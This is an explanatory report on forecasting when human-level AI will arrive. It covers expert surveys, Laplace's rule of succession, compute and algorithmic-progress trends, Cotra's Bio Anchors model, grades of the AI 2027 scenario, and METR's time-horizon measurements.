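The collection was also unrepresentative. AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries and added some missing forecasts, ending with 65, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these, about 70%, came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who publish a date also tend to have something exciting to report. AI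 Impacts found that the dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people.

The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler problem, because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. If there is still no AI at the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two thirds of those from 1990 and one third of those from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although these made up only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore look shorter than the full set even if forecasters keep making the same kinds of predictions. If the two sets look the same, as they did to Armstrong and Sotala, the later forecasters were probably making different predictions from the earlier ones. AI Impacts makes this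 objection, but adds that the predictions from before and after 2000 look alike when compared directly.

It can be rational to keep predicting that AI is about twenty years away. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year would give it even odds of arriving within about 23 years, whether asked in 1960 or in 2000. But forty years without success should have made this person doubt the 3%.

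### Forecasts that came out too late

Some AI forecasts have been too optimistic, but many since about 2006 have been too pessimistic, so adding some years to every date would not correct them all.

At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, fifty years after the original workshop, the organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report this vote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own survey from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of the 549 people they approached answered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the median year was 2050.

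It is too early to check these forecasts, but successive surveys show how they change. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the 2023 survey with the median date of 2047, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. A survey one year earlier had given 2060, so the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. Over the same year, the median date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues warn that different wordings of the same question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the change in the date for human-level AI. But wording probably doesn't explain the change here, because both surveys used the same definition. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely explanation.

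A well-calibrated forecaster will often change an estimate, but should not be able to predict the direction of the next change. If forecasts keep moving earlier, that suggests the original ones were too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is an extreme case of this shift toward earlier dates. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in 2018 his median date for AGI was 2070. By August 2026 he gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research before 2029.

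Forecasts with near deadlines are a better test, because people can score them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had models that reached it in July 2025. A single question proves little, but the people with the best general records did worse on this one. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, and there was no good base rate for this question.

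LEAP, another panel of experts and superforecasters, rates the impact AI may have by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), both groups had raised their expectations by the spring of 2026, nine months after they first answered.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a more mixed record. It has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. How good that score is depends on how bold the predictions were. The report scores them without stated probabilities, so the total cannot show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

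### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent forecast to receive public grades. It describes, month by month, how AI that speeds up AI research might lead to superintelligence. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

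*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% of what was predicted. At 75%, an event that the scenario placed twelve months after publication would happen after sixteen. That is a modest error for a forecast that many people found absurd. By comparison, Good expected in 1962 that a research explosion would happen in 16 years, and nothing like it had happened after 50.

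The scenario was less accurate about politics and society. It predicted that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and the leading American company would be protecting itself against top criminal hackers. Its authors say neither had happened. Their largest error was expecting the public to care more about AI than a survey showed.

The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, and the average depends on which quantities they include. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that a score of 80% for company finances combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuations, which were behind. The grades also mix errors about the starting point with errors about speed. Progress in how much AI speeds up software research looked especially slow, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the 2025 speedup.

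That same quantity then moved ahead of the scenario. After METR published its autumn report on the speedup at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the part due to AI was five months ahead. AI research may really have sped up that much since the summer, but some of the difference must come from how hard the speedup is to measure.

Forecasters have also moved their dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had studied the *AI 2027* models before publication, expected everything to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. According to the company, several of the scenario's authors moved toward its view during 2025. Then progress in coding surprised them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that a company would rather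 keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the latest round of revised forecasts, which people made after METR's report. One is from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. The piece also discusses many skeptics. Revisions prompted by the same report are roughly one piece of evidence, however many people make them, because they will all be wrong together if METR's estimate is too high.

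Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to check their calibration against. Shorter-term AI predictions partly fill this gap. Some were much too early and others much too late, so they support widening the range of forecast dates more than adding a fixed delay.

### What seventy years of failure imply

A forecast can also be based only on how long people have tried to build human-level AI, rather than on past predictions. They have tried since 1956 and have not yet succeeded, which should lower the estimated chance that they will succeed next year. How much it should lower the estimate depends on what one expected at the start.

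A standard tool for this is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If something has failed to happen in n trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next. Before the first trial the chance is therefore 1/2, which is absurdly high for AI in 1956. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, uses a generalized version in which the forecaster chooses the starting chance:

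chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

Here p is the chance of success in the first year of trying, and n is the number of years tried without success. With p = 1/300 and n = 70, the chance of success next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%.

The chance of failure throughout a longer period is the product of the yearly chances of failure. For the next ten years, this is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving 369/379. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or 2.6%.

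| Starting chance (p) | Chance within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.99% | 0.93% |

Seventy years of failure sharply lower the forecast of anyone who began with Laplace's 1/2 as the chance of success in the first year. They hardly affect the forecast of someone who began with 1/300, whose ten-year estimate falls only from 3.2% to 2.6%. That 2.6% is low almost entirely because the starting probability, set as of 1956, was already low. The failure to date is a good reason to reject the early views of Minsky and Good, but a more modest forecaster would have expected it.

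The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. One might start the count in 2012, when AlexNet made neural networks the leading approach, and treat earlier methods as a different enterprise. Müller and Bostrom wrote that for most AI researchers of their time, general AI was only a distant guiding idea, which is another reason to count fewer than seventy years. Starting in 2012 gives n = 14, which with p = 1/300 raises the ten-year chance only from 2.6% to 3.1%.

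Counting attempts by the amount of research instead of by years makes a much bigger difference. Suppose one attempt is the average yearly amount of AI research from 1956 to 2026, and the field has grown enough that the next ten years will contain as much research as the last seventy. Those ten years then contain seventy attempts instead of ten. With the same p for each attempt, the chance of success is 70/439, or 16%, about six times the earlier figure, even though both calculations use the same historical facts.

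The formula's main weakness is that it counts each year only as a success or failure and ignores partial progress. It would give the same forecast for 2027 if the best AI were still Deep Blue. A forecaster can correct this by treating 2.6% (odds of 10 to 369) as a starting point and updating it with Bayes' theorem. If today's general-purpose models are five times as likely to exist when human-level AI is less than ten years away as when it is further off, the probability rises to 12%. If they are fifty times as likely, it rises to 58%. By comparison, tripling p from 1/300 to 1/100 only about doubles the estimate.

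Someone who thinks language models are a dead end will put that ratio close to 1, which leaves the probability near 2.6%. A person who thinks they need only a few more improvements may put it well above 37, which makes the odds better than even. Both can accept the same count of failed years, and their disagreement is almost entirely about what current models can do and how fast they are improving.

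## Forecasting from the growth of computing power

Computing power has a common unit and decades of measurements, so many forecasters prefer it to milestones and surveys. They first estimate from past growth how much computing power there will be in some future year, then infer from that amount what AI will be able to do. The history of technology supports the first step fairly well, but the second has good support only within particular domains, and most of the disagreement is about how to extend it to general AI.

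### Moore's law and the price of computing

Intel co-founder Gordon Moore formulated Moore's law about transistor counts in 1965, according to MIT News. Forecasters of AI care more about a related trend, the number of operations a dollar buys. Genewein and colleagues report that this number has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, it doubles about every 20 months and grows roughly 37 billion-fold over sixty years.

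AI companies have also increased their spending on computing hardware about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. The growth in spending is much less likely to last than the fall in prices, because at that rate a budget of $1 billion would reach $9.5 trillion in ten years. If spending stayed level, cheaper hardware would give a company 58 times as much compute after ten years, compared with a million times as much if training runs kept growing at their recent rate.

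Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well such trends predict the future. They collected the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum, beer and solar power, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then pretended to stand at some past date, fitted a curve to the earlier data, and compared its forecasts with what happened. Two of the curves they tried were:

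Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the number of units produced so far, and B, m and w are constants fitted to each technology. In the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

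Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good, because production of almost all these technologies grew exponentially. If total production doubles every year and costs fall by 20% a year, costs also fall by 20% per doubling, and the data cannot show which law is right. The difference would matter if production slowed, for example after an AI investment boom ended. Chips would then keep getting cheaper at the same rate under Moore's law, but more slowly under Wright's law.

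Forecasts were less accurate the further they went into the future. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew linearly at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030. These ranges show only the typical size of an error, so the true cost could easily fall outside them.

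A forecast can be wrong by a large factor about the amount of computing power but by only a few years about the date. Suppose a twenty-year forecast of operations per dollar is five times too high, about the same error as in the solar range for 2030. At 1.5-fold growth a year, the predicted amount arrives four years late. A lasting change in the growth rate shifts the date much more. If growth slowed to 1.2-fold a year from the start, the improvement expected in twenty years would take about 44.

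### What more computing power bought in five domains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tested the second step, from computing power to performance. For chess, they collected programs from 1957 to 2019. They rated the earlier ones from matches against people and those after 2006 from the World Computer Chess Championship, since by then programs were too strong for human opponents. They used Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts the score. The relation they found was roughly:

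Elo rating = constant + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds 242 rating points, enough for the stronger player to expect about 80% of the points in a match. Adding the same amount of hardware raises the rating by less each time, so going from 10 machines to 20 adds 73 points, but going from 90 to 100 adds only 11. Ratings rose steadily because computing power kept multiplying. Chess programs used about 38% more computing power each year, which is worth 34 points by this formula, and their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year.

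The formula makes sense given how chess programs search. The game tree branches at every move, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work. If each further turn improves play by about the same amount, strength rises steadily only when computing power grows exponentially.

Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other four domains.

| Domain | Gain from ten times the computing power |
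|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | Three-day temperature forecasts improve by a third of a degree |
| Protein structure | 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale of accuracy |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points |

Differences in computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the domain, including 88% in chess. BP's case also shows that a problem can get harder while computers improve. Easy wells were running out, so with the same computing power, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. BP had to slightly more than double its computing power every year to keep the rate constant.

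A fit of this kind can attribute to computing power gains that came from better programs, because both improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary processor from 1994. That is hard to reconcile with their estimate that everything except computing power explains only 12% of the variation. Deep Fritz, like Deep Blue, beat a world champion, although it searched 25 times more slowly. By the formula, the slower search should have made it about 340 points weaker.

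A fit for one domain also doesn't show how much computing power another will need. Chess and Go programs gained almost the same number of points from each tenfold increase in computing power, but by Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate, AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much hardware as Deep Blue. Someone who knew this figure in 1997 and extended the growth rate of chess machines would have expected AlphaGo's victory around 2025, but it came in 2016. Nobody knew the figure in 1997, and the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go.

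In some domains, the trend line relating performance to computing power must eventually flatten because performance has a maximum. For example, an oil company cannot strike oil in more than 100% of its wells. For general ability, forecasters have no agreed scale on which to draw such a line.

### Forecasts from the size of the brain

Some forecasters have used the human brain as a substitute for that scale. They estimate how many operations a second the brain performs, then predict when a computer of a given price will match it. Hans Moravec started with the retina in his 1988 estimate, because engineers knew roughly how much computing it took to detect edges and motion in an image. He put the retina's work at about a billion operations a second and the whole brain's at 10,000 times that, or 10 trillion. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by 2030. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil used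 a figure of 10^16, a thousand times higher, and expected human-level AI in 2029.

Even if estimates of the brain's speed differ a thousandfold, the resulting forecasts are only 17 years apart when operations per dollar grow 1.5-fold a year. The more serious problem is that a fast enough computer still needs the right program. Moravec's hardware forecast did well, because graphics cards costing less than $1,000 reached 10 trillion operations a second several years before 2030, but those cards were not human-level machines. Kurzweil's date may yet prove right, but an estimate of the brain's speed does not show how much computing it takes to produce the right program.

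### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate that missing quantity in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors. Machine learning produces a program by training, so she asked how much compute it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, and when somebody could afford it. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains the method and assesses the result in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

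The anchors are guesses about the training requirement, each based on something in biology.

| Anchor | Compute needed for training |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as one human brain uses while growing up |
| Evolution | As much as all animal brains have used throughout evolution |
| Genome | Enough to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
| Neural network | Enough to train a network comparable to the brain on tasks lasting seconds, hours to weeks, or years |

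For the lifetime anchor, suppose the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor is much larger, a number with more than forty digits, and nearly all of that computation comes from nematode worms.

The neural network anchor depends heavily on what Cotra called the horizon, which is how long a model must act during training before it receives feedback on its performance. With a horizon of one hour, each piece of feedback requires 3,600 times as much experience as with a horizon of one second. This horizon is a property of the training tasks, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks a trained model can complete.

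Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 operations to train, and Alexander puts the goal at about a trillion times as many. To estimate when developers would reach it, Cotra projected how quickly companies would raise their spending, computing would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the number of operations needed. Her median date was around 2053.

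Cotra had the least confidence in her estimate for algorithms, and wrote that she had done very little research on it. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet's performance. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold because she thought researchers could work directly on their ImageNet scores, while nobody could yet measure progress toward a model that would transform the economy. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

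### Why the date was probably too late

In 2025 John Crox compared the estimates in Bio Anchors and in a later version of the model with data from the research group Epoch AI.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's estimate | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. That 3.6 appears twice in the table is a coincidence.) With steady growth, the time to cover twelve orders of magnitude is:

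years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach the requirement in about 22 years, or 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in about 12 years, or 2032. The full models give different dates because they used ranges of requirements and more complicated growth. When Crox put Epoch's figures into the later version, which also allowed for AI speeding up research, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

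Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. In the simplified calculation, correcting only the estimate for physical compute shortens the wait from 22 years to 18, while correcting only the one for algorithms shortens it to 13. Even Hernandez and Brown's original figure of a 1.7-fold annual improvement, without Cotra's reduction, would have given about 18 years.

Alexander's explanation is that Cotra relied on an easy task. By the later 2010s, researchers had already found most of the simple ways to match AlexNet, while the best general models still had much room to improve. If he is right, this is an example of the problem with using narrow AI as evidence, and it made the forecast too late. But the task cannot be the whole explanation, because Genewein and colleagues give a threefold yearly improvement on the same AlexNet standard. A sample of six models was probably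 too small, and Cotra's own adjustment made the estimate worse.

The training requirement received much more attention than algorithms but affected the result less. Tasks lasting a week are 168 times as long as tasks lasting an hour, but when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, using one instead of the other changes the forecast date by only about two years. An error in the yearly growth rate, however, compounds for as long as the forecast runs. The blogger nostalgebraist made part of this point early on, objecting that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. His main target was Moore's law, but he also complained that the estimate for algorithms relied on one paper about image classifiers.

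Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra let readers change the values, but her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. With a range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold for algorithms, the simplified sum would have given 13 to 22 years, even with her figure for physical compute unchanged.

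### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers still disagree about the rate. Ho and colleagues estimate it from their capability scores, using a simple relation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability score, F is the compute used to train it, k measures how much capability increases with additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, since any difference in their capability should come from compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

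The result depends heavily on k. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate separately for three families of four models each and got about 5, 4 and 20. The third family had a lower k, meaning that compute had raised capability less, so better algorithms had to account for more of the progress. Allowing for statistical error as well, the plausible range was from 1 (no algorithmic progress) to 50.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Effective compute, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
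|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 3-fold | 10.8-fold | 12 |
| 6-fold | 22-fold | 9 |
| 50-fold | 180-fold | 5 |

If the count starts in 2020, the last row gives 2025 as the date for AGI. AGI did not arrive by then, so either algorithms improved more slowly than the rate in that row or the requirement is larger than twelve orders of magnitude, and we can't tell which from the missed date alone.

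Multiplying the two kinds of growth also assumes that they are independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that they may not be, because many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a company discovered it while training small models and then moved to large ones, measured algorithmic progress would continue for a while with no further discoveries. Measured progress would also slow if training runs stopped growing. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, in which case the distortion in their figures is small. It is a greater concern for outsiders who compare models several years apart.

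Genewein and colleagues calculate a combined rate by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. This is close to Epoch's 10.7, but the two calculations draw on much the same research, so they are not really independent.

The latest evidence suggests that algorithms have recently mattered more than larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By comparison, if training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23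 operations, they would have reached about 2 × 10^26 by 2026.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure for Claude includes reinforcement learning, in which a model already trained on text attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. A commenter there pointed out that the figure covers only "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more than 10^26 FLOPs. Other companies may also need more computing power than Anthropic. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do.

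*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, by 机器之心, explains that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The total for the final training run therefore leaves out much of the compute that leads to a better algorithm. A forecaster who counts only the largest runs, as Cotra did, may see compute growing slowly while a company's total use of it grows quickly.

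### The dispute over the whole method

Yudkowsky thought that adjusting the numbers could not fix Bio Anchors. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. People became able to build airplanes between 1900 and 1920, for example, but that change could not have been described as a steady gain in efficiency. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. AI would then arrive before Cotra's date whether or not deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was enough.

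Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date but mostly wrong about why. By early 2026 no new approach had replaced deep learning, which had improved faster than Cotra expected. Alexander sees only two breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, well before Cotra's report, and around 2024 developers began to train reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer. He considers the second too small to be the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. He also defends the stranger anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like network trained on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

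Critics replied that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken roughly a hundred times as much as the one before, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than training compute. Some of Kaplan's data support the critics. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its reasoning model o3 on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Yet o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of benchmark results, 149 to 137, so a forecaster who relied on pretraining loss alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as the more capable model.

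One can also accept this and still defend the method. Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, and beyond some point it would be cheaper to hire a person. Reasoning models may therefore have brought a single gain worth a few years of progress, after which the older trend would continue. Another defence is to count them as algorithmic progress, as Ho and colleagues do. But any advance can be counted that way after it happens, and if the term covers every possible discovery, a steady past rate is no longer much evidence that the next discovery will be of a similar size.

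The relation between training and capability has also become less stable recently. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured gains in capability have not sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

Alexander's point that the extreme anchors cancel out is weaker than the rest of his defense. Two estimates with opposite errors can average to the right answer, but that is no reason to trust either of them. The evolution anchor would be informative only if the brain activity of nematodes were related to the computation needed to train an AI, and nobody has shown that it is. The plausible anchor therefore needs its own justification. Its forecast may be right, since computing power grows so fast that even a hundredfold error in the requirement would shift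 the date by only about two years, but there is no past case to check it against.

Alexander observes that the corrected date of 2030 fits current expectations, but this is not an independent check either, because many of the forecasters who hold those expectations start from the same measurements of compute and algorithms. At Epoch's rate, effective compute has grown about 1.5 million-fold since 2020, or a little over six of the twelve orders of magnitude. The simplified sum can therefore be properly tested in the early 2030s.

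Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about timing, but his argument gave no rate or requirement that anyone could measure. Cotra published her assumptions, and within five years Crox could identify the one that had caused most of the error. Being able to trace the error is a substantial advantage of her method, even though its headline date was wrong. It would not help, however, if AGI needed a discovery that none of these measurements reflect.

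Computing trends are a firmer basis for forecasting how soon today's AI will become cheap than for forecasting when superintelligence will arrive, because the computing power that today's AI requires is already known. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without more spending, better hardware and algorithms will cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If that continues, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today will cost about $1,000 or less in ten years.

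## Trends measured on general-purpose models

A forecast based on computing power has to guess how that power translates into general ability. Since about 2019, researchers have also been able to track what general-purpose models can do and extrapolate the trend. METR keeps the best-known record of this kind. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. By November 2026, the best models could complete about half of those that take a working week.

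That is a roughly 700-fold increase, or more than nine doublings, in under four years. This short record covers a wide range of ability, and all of it comes from systems that can attempt almost any task in text, so it bears more directly on superintelligence than chess ratings do. But developers built nearly all these models in much the same way during a single investment boom, so nobody knows how the trend would change if money or training data ran short.

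### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR uses tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement of human time and relied on an expert's estimate.

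An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. Its chance of success is then 35% on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 12 minutes or less.

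The 50% time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so the horizon is not the time an agent can work alone, though people often misread it that way. The 50% is also an average across tasks, and an agent's odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a failed task again therefore helps less than it would if every task had even odds.

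The human times are uncertain too. METR's workers are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. But METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting those failures would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual workers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the slope. This might happen if METR's better engineers took the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test it.

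### The November 2026 update

METR's original data, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. The longest tasks were also the least well measured, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that it thought would take eight hours or more.

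By May 2026 the best models could do so many of METR's tasks that METR labelled any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. METR researcher David Rein had already warned about the latest estimates, saying "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore used a new task set in the November update, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The main results, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models still doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubled every seven months.

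Models still lagged on work that calls for judgment, such as designing evaluations, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes this to the limits of reinforcement learning, which developers have used to improve models at coding and mathematics. The method works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

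These tests measure how good models are at judgment today but not how fast they are improving. METR earlier compared other domains and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. If judgment follows that pattern, even a large gap in task length means a fairly short delay. A domain where the horizon is 100 times shorter is only two years behind if its horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but 13 years behind if it doubles every two years.

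### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues measure progress without timing people. Single benchmarks soon become saturated, but if some models took both an easy test and a harder one, their scores show how the two tests compare, and a researcher can link many benchmarks this way. Ho and colleagues do so with the formula:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores together. The units are arbitrary, with zero set at the difficulty of one particular benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

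The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To give the units a meaning, Ho and colleagues matched their scores with METR's results:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's score corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours. Extending the trend from October 2025 to October 2028 gives a projected score of about 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The range is wide because small differences in score correspond to large differences in time horizon. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, and a difference of 0.2 units is enough to double the horizon.

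The projection has been fairly accurate so far. The formula gives about 27 hours for November 2026, and METR measured about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. But the conversion formula was fitted to METR's data, so this result does not independently confirm METR's trend.

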